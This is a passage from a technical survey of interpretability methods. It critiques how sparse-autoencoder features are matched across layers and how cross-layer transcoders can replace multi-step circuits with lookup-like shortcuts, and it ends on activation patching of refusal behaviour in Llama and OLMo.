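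Features do seem to change sharply between layers 0 and 1 in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same GPT-2 SAEs as Balcells and colleagues and counted a feature as matched if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with one at the next layer. From layer 0 to layer 1, 86.8% of GPT-2 features had no match, compared with 16.0% from layer 1 to layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and they fell below 5% in later layers.

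Yet the panic feature's firing was correlated at 0.97 across the same first step in GPT-2. If its direction turned as most others did, it kept responding to the same words along a new direction. This would be the rotation case again, in which the old probe fails but a refitted one works. Layer 0 in these SAEs is the activation before the first layer has run, so it contains little besides the token and its position. The first layer can change every token's vector a lot while keeping different words distinguishable.

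### Flow graphs and a particle-physics feature

Laptev and colleagues extended cosine matching to show where a feature comes from. They take a feature in the residual stream after a given layer and find the most similar decoder vector in each of three other dictionaries, trained on the residual stream before that layer, the MLP's output and the attention block's output. A high cosine with only the earlier residual stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. A high cosine with only the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. If the cosine is high with both the earlier residual stream and either output, the layer probably modified an existing feature. Repeating this from layer to layer gives what they call a flow graph.

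One graph starts from a layer-24 feature in Gemma 2 2B labelled as particle physics and the Standard Model. Traced backwards, the labels concern particle physics or related scientific terms all the way down to layer 7, with two places where the MLP contributed heavily:

| Layer | Label | Cosine with the previous layer's feature | Cosine with the MLP feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions | 0.48 | 0.79 (gauge theories) |
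| 7 | Particle physics measurements | 0.30 | 0.82 (datasets and classification) |

The layer-6 feature concerns the search for dark matter. The labels become vaguer at lower layers, covering study results and causes at layer 3 and neglect or care in family relationships at layer 0.

This path is hard to call a single feature. The method always takes the best available match, so it will produce a path down to layer 0 from any starting point. At layer 7, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.30, so they are 73 degrees apart. If the contributions from the layer-6 feature and the MLP are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines with the new direction give their shares of it. About 9% then comes from the layer-6 feature and 67% from the MLP, with 24% from neither. By the same calculation, the shares at layer 17 are 23% from the previous layer's feature and 62% from the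 MLP. In one of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut a path wherever the cosine with the previous layer falls below 0.5, and that rule would cut this path at both layers.

The matches carry some causal information. When Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's closest predecessor from the activations, the feature switched off more often than when they removed a random one of its five closest. They also suppressed talk about physics better when they reduced matched features at several layers instead of only the features they had started from. But among the active features they sampled, the largest group had no active matched predecessor. Some of these may have been matching errors, and others may have come from combinations that a single best match can't capture.

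The graphs may also help explain odd steering results. Earlier researchers had found that strongly boosting a layer-12 feature labelled as mentions of London made Gemma write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues traced the feature back and found features with fashion-related labels in the first half of the model. This suggests a possible explanation, but such a link is easier to find when the steering result is already known.

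### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by training a single SAE on all layers, so that each feature has the same direction at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, mostly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer varied from token to token. They had expected features to stay active once they switched on, because the residual stream carries information forward.

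To measure this, they treated each feature's activation as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. If a feature fires with equal strength at only layer 3 on half of its tokens and only layer 9 on the rest, its variance is 9 over all tokens but 0 for any one token. In the Pythia models, the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over all tokens. A feature's variance over all tokens was in turn 54% to 88% of the total variance for all features together, so most features were used at many depths, but on different tokens.

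Lawson and colleagues tested whether features are active at few layers per token because their directions change from one layer to the next. They used the tuned lens to translate every layer into more similar coordinates. Features then stayed active at somewhat more layers per token, but the overall pattern didn't change. The SAE's design may also contribute. It keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation, so a feature that slips from 32nd to 33rd place drops to zero even if the model's activation has barely changed. Training also doesn't encourage the SAE to use the same feature at consecutive layers. The pattern might be weaker in larger models, because features were active at more layers in the larger Pythia models.

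*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) describes a newer method that does reward continuity. It trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting from the last layer and working backwards. In eight language models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with comparable SAEs, partly because the method trains them to. The paper's ablation experiments are better evidence that the links affect the model's computation.

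*ReSAE* (2026), by Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and removes what layers have in common. They argue that separate SAEs waste entries on relearning information that the residual stream carries forward. They fit a linear map A and an offset c from an earlier layer to a later one, and train the later SAE only on what the map can't predict:

r = h(later) − A h(earlier) − c

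A feature that the model only passes on then needs no entry in the later dictionary. To follow it, a researcher would multiply its decoder vector by A, which accounts for a change in direction that a plain cosine comparison doesn't. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs reconstructed less of the activations' variance than ordinary SAEs did (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). But when Poduval and colleagues reconstructed all four layers from clean activations, these SAEs harmed the model's predictions less. When errors from one replaced layer could reach the next, ordinary SAEs still did better at the smallest numbers of active features. Cross-layer transcoders go further than either method, because one feature can write to many layers.

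### Strongly matched pairs are mostly names

A high decoder cosine is useful only if the paired features represent the same thing. Cho and colleagues scored each pair by how many standard deviations its cosine lay above a random baseline, then used a model to measure how similar the features' automatic labels were in meaning. In GPT-2, pairs that scored above 50 had a mean label similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

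The cut-off of 50 is hard to interpret. The cosine between two random vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so even identical directions would score only 28 against that baseline. Cho and colleagues must have used a narrower baseline, perhaps from the best of many random matches. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the order of the pairs, and the difference in label similarity is large.

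The larger limitation is the kind of feature that persisted. Cho and colleagues inspected the strongest pairs by hand and found that nearly all were features for a single word, usually a name such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott". They must have used a loose standard, because the examples come from layers 5 and 6, where their formal test found only two single-word features in each layer. Names are an easy case, because the model can detect "Cruz" from the token itself and a labeller can hardly miss it. High persistence on names is little reason to expect the same of a feature for deception, since deception depends on a whole conversation.

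### Transitions that decoder cosine misses

A layer can also combine several directions into a feature that resembles none of them. If the feature is the sum of n equally strong directions at right angles, its cosine with each of them is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two directions, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. A search for cosines above 0.7 would miss any feature made from three or more such directions.

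Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such cases between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They describe each transition as a triple, s + u → t. The state feature s is already in the residual stream after layer 7, the update feature u is in the output of layer 8's MLP, and the target feature t is in the residual stream after layer 8. They found and tested triples in three steps:

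1. Run 20 million tokens through the model and record which features are active together.
2. Score each triple by how far t's average activation when s and u are both active differs from what their separate effects would predict. With E for an average, this is (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]), divided by t's standard deviation.
3. At tokens where s and u are both active, remove u's contribution from the MLP output and measure how much t changes, again in standard deviations.

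Of the 262,735 triples that passed the filters, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong triples, the decoder vector of t had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with those of both s and u. Even with the cut-off lowered to 0.4, a search by cosine similarity would miss 62.1% of the strong triples.

Among triples where u and t had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, removing u had a strong effect 70.2% of the time. A high decoder cosine is therefore a fairly reliable sign of a real link, but relying on it misses most other links.

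This doesn't establish that t needs s and u together. The intervention removed only u and used s to select the tokens. In a separate test, removing s strongly changed u in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, so earlier features do influence what the MLP writes. To show that t depends on the combination, researchers would have to remove s alone, u alone, and both together, then compare the effects on t. The count of triples may also be higher than the number of separate links, because the same u and t can appear in many triples with different state features.

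Two standard deviations may also be a lenient threshold for sparse features. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 with a strength of 10 and is otherwise zero, its standard deviation is about 0.32. A change of 0.64, or 6% of its strength when it fires, would count as strong.

The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring triples between layers 21 and 22, and 12,139 of them had a strong effect. A cosine cut-off of 0.7 would miss 53.6% of those. They also took the top 30,000 triples ranked by cosine alone, which recovered 68.2% of the strong triples when they used the cosine between u and t, but only 13.8% when they used the cosine between s and t. Comparing one residual-stream dictionary with the next, as SAE Match does, would therefore miss much of what an MLP dictionary could find.

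### Two to three per cent in a model of cells

Matching by direction worked far less well outside language. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's active genes as input. Only 2% to 3% of features at any layer had a match at the next one. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4 and 10 at layer 8. None had a match beyond layer 11.

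The features that persisted were also less likely to match known biology. Kendiukhov checked whether the genes that activate a feature most strongly belong to a known biological process or pathway. They did for 59.6% of the layer-0 features that lasted at most three layers, but for only 3.7% of those that lasted longer. In GPT-2, by contrast, the persistent features had the clearest labels.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its features at every layer. This may be true, but the low match rate is only indirect evidence. The match rate depends on how similar two directions must be to count as a match. Kendiukhov required a cosine of 0.7 when comparing SAE features with the main axes of variation. If the comparison between layers used a similar threshold, it was much stricter than the 0.3 used by Cho and colleagues. SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds also learn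 partly different features, so some of the mismatch would appear even if the layers were identical. Training two SAEs on one Geneformer layer and matching their features would show how much of the mismatch arises this way.

### Labels are less reliable at some depths

Several of these results depend on automatic labels, which a language model usually writes after seeing the tokens that activate a feature most. If labels are worse at some layers, features there will seem to change meaning more often than they do. Balagansky and colleagues suspect this happened in Gemma's early layers, because the share of matching labels fell almost to zero there but the rate at which paired features fired together did not. Features in those layers may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe.

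The share of Geneformer features linked to a known biological process or pathway also varies with depth: 58.6% at layer 0, 45.4% at layer 8, 56.2% at layer 11 and 47.0% at layer 17. These labels come from statistical tests against biological databases, not from a language model. The dip at layer 8 may mean that features there represent something biologists have no standard term for, so a missing label is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

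Labels can be imprecise even for the simplest features. For GPT-2 features that respond to a single word, Cho and colleagues found that the label contained the word only 64% of the time. The panic feature's labels can mislead because they changed from the word "panic" at layer 2 to urgency or crisis at layer 4, as if the concept had broadened, even though the correlation at each step was 0.99. Balcells and colleagues propose using such conflicts to find bad labels. If two neighbouring features fire almost identically but their labels have nothing in common, at least one label is probably wrong.

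## Cross-layer transcoders and the MIT licence prompt

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes the need to match features between separately trained dictionaries, because one of its features can write to many layers. Researchers use CLTs to trace the circuit that leads from a prompt to the model's next word. But a feature that can write to much later layers can skip steps that the model takes, so a circuit found with a CLT may look quite different from one found with another tool.

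### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP block. It takes the block's input x(ℓ), turns it into a long list of feature activations a(ℓ), nearly all of them zero, and predicts the block's output y(ℓ) from that list. Leaving out constant terms, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write the two steps as

a(ℓ) = σ(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(ℓ) a(ℓ)

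E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, and each column of the decoder matrix D(ℓ) is the vector that one feature adds to the output. The function σ is usually JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

A CLT computes its features in the same way, but it predicts each MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

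Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a 26-layer model, a feature at the first layer has 26 decoder vectors and a feature at the last layer has one. These vectors can point in different directions, so a CLT can represent a concept whose direction changes across layers.

Transcoders suit circuit tracing better than SAEs. An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that follows, so tracing one SAE feature's effect on another means going through an MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so if researchers also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for a given prompt, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors.

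A CLT takes a lot of compute to train because it has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

### From crosscoders to circuit tracing

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) grew out of work at Anthropic. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) started from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. They argued that those neurons can be in different layers. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, two neighbouring layers can each do part of the same step, almost as if they ran in parallel. A tool that covers one layer would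 find only part of the feature in each.

Cross-layer transcoders are also meant to avoid counting a feature again at every layer it passes through. Suppose two features are present over five layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 entries (five, five and three) to describe these three concepts.

Their first remedy was the crosscoder, a dictionary whose features can read from and write to many layers at once. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower training loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers have a lot in common. However, it needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most features' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially.

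A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a crosscoder whose features read from one layer and predict MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues reported early experiments with CLTs and warned that tracing circuits this way would probably give a causal account that differs from how the model works.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a full method around the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The method replaces the model's MLPs with the CLT and draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the CLT's errors in reproducing the MLPs' outputs. Its links show how much each node contributes to later ones. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. When this CLT replaced the MLPs, the model's top guess for the next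 token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had left out any on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

They compared this CLT with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. On average over their test prompts, the switch to a CLT improved the graphs' scores more than any other change of method. The table gives examples, with both scores from one prompt and the path lengths from another:

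| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. Path length is the number of links between a token and the output.

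Ameisen and colleagues list shorter paths as one of the CLT's main advantages because a reader has fewer steps to interpret and a single missing feature is less likely to break the path. Shorter paths improve the explanation only if the steps they leave out were duplicates.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven features in a row that all represented Copenhagen. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a model would need such a chain because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so the model has to keep amplifying a signal to stop newer ones from drowning it out. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole chain to features at layer 1.

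But the same per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not contain this loop. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the model really contains the loop, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

### A two-step circuit in one step

Nobody knows the true circuit in a large model, so researchers built a toy network by hand to test whether a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would find the steps they knew it contained. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

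It has two MLP layers. With ReLU(x) meaning x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If it's the other way round, f is 1. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

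which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. All nine quantities have their own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no doubt about what the network does. It first compares the pairs, then combines the results.

The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second-layer features read only e, f, g and h and fired only when both pairs differed, which matches the real circuit. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had only eight live features, all in the first layer. Four each fired on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one. The other four fired on inputs where a pair matched, and cancelled the results that should be zero.

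The CLT had learned a lookup table. It is easy to write such a table by hand for the final answer:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term is 1 for exactly one of the four "yes" inputs and 0 for the other 15. The formula gives the right answer on every input in the training data without computing whether a differs from b.

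It matters which of the two descriptions the network follows, because they give the same outputs only on the 16 inputs. When a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are 1, e is 2 in the real network and the other three are 0, so i is 1. All four terms of the handwritten table are 0. A researcher who relied on the table would mispredict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where predictions matter most. Even agreement on every possible input wouldn't settle how the network works, since one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication.

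Steering experiments would not reveal the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by suppressing a feature's output over a range of layers in the real model and letting the remaining layers run. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of removing it fairly well (rank correlation 0.72). Suppose researchers suppress the toy CLT feature that writes e, g and i for the input (1, −1, 1, −1). If they suppress its output at both layers, they remove i directly. If they suppress it only at the first layer, the real second-layer neuron loses its input and i still disappears, so both results match the incorrect graph's prediction.

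### The price of an extra decoder

The CLT's training objective favours the lookup table. Besides the reconstruction error, Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature by

λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

Here a is the feature's activation, c and λ are constants, and d is the vector made by joining all of the feature's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input when the input is small, then levels off at 1.

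Suppose a feature has N decoder vectors, each of length r. The joined vector has length √(N r²), or r√N, so writing to 16 layers makes the quantity inside the tanh only four times as large as writing to one. If the penalty summed the 16 lengths instead, that quantity would be 16 times as large, the same total as for 16 features that each write to one layer. The joint penalty is therefore smaller when the CLT uses one early feature in place of several later ones.

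The obvious fix is to add up the lengths separately, but when someone tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models, the spread of active features over the layers hardly changed. Lindsey and colleagues had also used separate lengths in their 2024 crosscoder experiments, although they noted that the joint version gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features.

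The tanh may explain this disappointing result. Take a feature for which c · r · a is 1 at each layer it writes to, and set λ to 1:

| Arrangement | Inside the tanh | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, one decoder | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature, 16 decoders, joint length | 4 | 0.999 |
| One feature, 16 decoders, lengths added | 16 | 1.000 |
| 16 features, one decoder each | 1 for each feature | 12.2 |

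Adding the lengths separately makes almost no difference here, because the penalty for one feature can never exceed 1. The change matters more for weak features. If c · r · a is 0.1, it raises the penalty for the feature with 16 decoders from 0.38 to 0.92, while 16 separate features would have a total penalty of 1.59. To remove the discount altogether, developers would have to apply the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and add the results. In CLTs that keep only the k strongest features, extra decoders add no penalty.

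The sparsity penalty does not penalise a lookup table for its size, because it depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist. In a version of the toy network with ten pairs, the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons, while a table with an entry for every "yes" input would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, features. Only one of those features would be active on any "yes" input. The size of the dictionary does limit the table. A model of real language has far too many possible inputs for a complete table, so the CLT would have to learn some intermediate steps, though common phrases could still get entries of their own.

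Another option is to limit how far ahead a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. In an 80-layer model this would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar restriction on crosscoders and found no especially good window size, because the loss got steadily worse as the window shrank. A restricted crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that used the same compute.

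### Early features in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs in real language models take shortcuts, they should use many features in the first layers and few in later ones. The researchers who built the toy network trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens. The CLT's L0 was much higher in the first layer than in later ones, often by a factor of more than three, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar L0 at every layer. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so the difference doesn't come from joint training.

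They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of memorised texts, handwritten prompts and sentences from the internet. For each prompt, they added up how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose in a roughly straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because different teams trained the two tools.

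CLTs would produce both results if they skipped steps, but also if they worked as intended. If a concept appears in the first layer and persists, a CLT should represent it there once and need fewer features later. The Copenhagen chain is an example. The results show that CLTs move features towards the start of the network, but not how many of the missing later features were duplicates and how many were separate steps.

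### Two explanations of one word

The MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of free software, gives users the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty, so it has evidently memorised the text. The researchers asked whether the model uses its general knowledge of grammar here or a separate memory of the licence, and got a different answer from each tool.

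In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". The first group promotes any form of the word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". Its input comes from features that recognise "and/or" and the software licence, and from some tokens particular to this licence. The second group is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes other such verbs too, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". Its input comes from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The researchers concluded that the model applies its ordinary grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

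The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", and another that fires at exactly the commas in this list. But both features get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group. From this graph alone, they would have concluded that the model had memorised the phrase and used no general grammar to complete it.

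Changing the licence's wording could help distinguish these explanations. If the model uses grammar, it should predict another verb in the right form. If it uses only a lookup, a small change could make its prediction fail.

The researchers have some evidence that the verb group is real. They tested it on 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired where expected on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Steering two of these features, at layers 22 and 25, at a strength of −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same steering shifted the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

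This shows that the directions affect verb forms in Gemma, not only in the transcoder. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them to complete the licence. Both layers are close to the output, so pushing against a direction that promotes present-tense verbs could favour "selling" even if the model had recalled "sell" from memory. Setting the features to zero would be a better test than reversing them.

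The strongest defence of the CLT is that nobody knows the true circuit. Gemma might look the phrase up, in which case the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders show a step that doesn't exist. The researchers acknowledge this. They also mention that CLTs did badly on memorised sequences, which they couldn't explain. A tool biased towards lookup tables should do well on such sequences, so their theory is incomplete.

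The verb group might also be missing because Gemma's CLT divided it into narrower features that are hard to recognise, rather than because CLT features write across layers. Large dictionaries tend to split a general feature into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues took 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a CLT feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the CLT grew. Training the two kinds of transcoder with the same data and dictionary size, and repeating the comparison on many prompts, would help rule out this explanation. More prompts would also show how often the tools disagree, since a single prompt shows only that they can.

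### Image models and five languages

The advantage in fidelity that Ameisen and colleagues reported didn't appear in image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both kinds of transcoder on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. They replaced all 12 of its MLPs at every position and measured how often it still classified pictures correctly:

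| Dataset | Original model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The CLT did slightly worse on all three. Both tools stayed within half a percentage point of the original when they replaced the MLPs only at the position that summarises the picture. The researchers still continued with CLTs because a CLT also attributes part of a later layer's output to each earlier layer.

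Those shares are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. At image-patch positions, most of the credit for each layer's output went to that layer's own features, even though training put little or no penalty on extra decoders. A CLT therefore doesn't always move the work to the early layers. At the summary position, the credit was spread over many layers, which Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret as the model itself gathering information from all depths. They checked the shares by removing the highest-ranked layer's contribution to the CLT's final output, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54% to 74.94%. This confirms that the contribution matters to the CLT's reconstruction, but not that the model builds its output from the same parts.

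Whether skipped steps undermine a study depends on what the study concludes. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then measured how evenly each CLT feature's activity was spread across the five languages. Features in the middle layers were shared the most, while those in the early and late layers were more language-specific. This held whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training data, and in a model trained without English.

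A bias towards early features is unlikely to have created this result, since it would remove features from the middle layers and there is no obvious reason it would make the remaining ones multilingual. But it could affect another finding by Harrasse and colleagues, that late features for the output language get their information directly from early features and input tokens. A CLT would show the same direct link if the model passed the information through several intermediate steps and the CLT skipped them. When they swapped one language's late features for another's, words in the new language became more likely. This shows that the late features affect the output, but not that they get their information directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same models would be a useful second way to examine whether the link is direct.

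### Features that are single neurons

Transcoders are supposed to improve on neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. They compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the input and output weights, respectively, of every neuron in the same MLP. They called a feature a neuron feature if both vectors had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's weights.

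In a typical transcoder, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but most of the activations in late layers. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they were 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of the activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they were 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations.

Neuron features also seem to be the part of the transcoder that best matches the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how each MLP's output responds to a small change in its input, and compared this with the transcoder's response. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features that match known arithmetic neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

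Most of this work concerns per-layer transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran a preliminary test on two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its squared decoder length in later layers. The more a feature resembled a neuron, the smaller this share tended to be (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer and model). For features that resembled no neuron, the share was usually above 80%. Since neuron features were the faithful ones in per-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the links across layers are not faithful to the model.

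This is a reasonable suspicion, but the correlation would be negative even if CLTs worked perfectly. A feature that several layers build together would resemble no single neuron, and its decoder would write to all of those layers. CLTs were originally meant to find such features. The test of responses to small changes could help separate the two explanations, but in CLTs it would have to cover several layers at once.

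Researchers can check a CLT graph against one built from neurons. Each neuron belongs to a definite layer, so a neuron graph can't replace a two-step circuit with a feature that skips the first step. Neuron graphs are harder to interpret, partly because neurons have several meanings and partly because, when researchers keep only the strongest neurons, a smaller share of the influence traces back to the input. For the licence prompt, finding verb-form neurons in the late layers of a neuron graph would support the per-layer account.

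### The ablation that would separate them

Researchers can tell a persistent feature from a skipped step by subtracting an earlier layer's output from what a later MLP reads, while leaving that output in the residual stream for the rest of the model. If the two layers compute the same feature in parallel, the later one will still contribute to it. If the later layer turns the earlier layer's intermediate result into something new, its contribution will disappear.

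In the toy network with input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1. If the second layer can't read them, i falls from 1 to 0, which shows that the second layer depends on the first. The CLT's lookup table would predict no change, because it computes i from the original inputs. In a different network, both layers read the inputs directly, and the first writes 0.6 of a feature and the second writes 0.4. Preventing the second layer from reading the first layer's output leaves the total at 1.

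Deleting the earlier layer's output altogether wouldn't show whether a network has an intermediate step. It would make i fall to 0 in the first network, which has one, and make the shared feature fall to 0.4 in the second, which doesn't.

Amplification complicates the test. If the second layer adds 0.4 only because it detects the 0.6 already there, blocking the handoff removes the 0.4 even though only one concept is involved. The researchers who proposed the test suggest counting the earlier layer as a separate step if it writes in a direction nearly at right angles to the later layer's. But the same concept can change direction as it moves through a model, and Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs pass on many features with only their direction changed.

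Comparing when the features fire would be safer. In the toy network, e is active whenever a is 1 and b is −1, whatever c and d are, so it can't be an early version of i. The Copenhagen features in a chain should fire on nearly the same text, while the Denmark feature should also fire on text about Denmark that never mentions Copenhagen. The Denmark loop would be a good first case to test in a real model. Researchers could block the Denmark feature's output from reaching the later Copenhagen features and see whether those features weaken. If they do, the CLT graph has left out a step that the model uses.

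## Attributing a behaviour to early or late layers

In September 2026, a comparison of two chat models seemed to show that adding harmful content to a request pushes Llama-3.1-8B towards refusing, but removing it has almost no effect. OLMo-3-7B responded to both changes. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced most of this difference to the layer where the effect was measured.

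### Patching at layer 16 and at layer 12

The comparison used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break the procedure into three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the signal of interest, and save those activations too.
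3. Repeat one of the runs, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the other run, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore it. The Gemma experiment that copied the end-of-turn activation between two runs used this kind of patching.

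Reblitz-Richardson paired similar requests that differed in how harmful they were. Patching in one direction adds harmful content ("engage"), and patching in the other removes it ("disengage"). The effect is how far the activation just before the model's reply moves along a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones. An asymmetry score compares the two effects:

A = (|engage| − |disengage|) / (|engage| + |disengage|)

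A score of 1 means that only adding harmful content has an effect, −1 means that only removing it does, and 0 means that the effects are equally large. At layer 16, adding harmful content moved Llama by 0.142 and removing it moved Llama by −0.014, which gives a score of 0.128/0.156, or 0.82. The scores at layer 12 were very different:

| Patched layer | Llama | OLMo | Difference (before rounding) |
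|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

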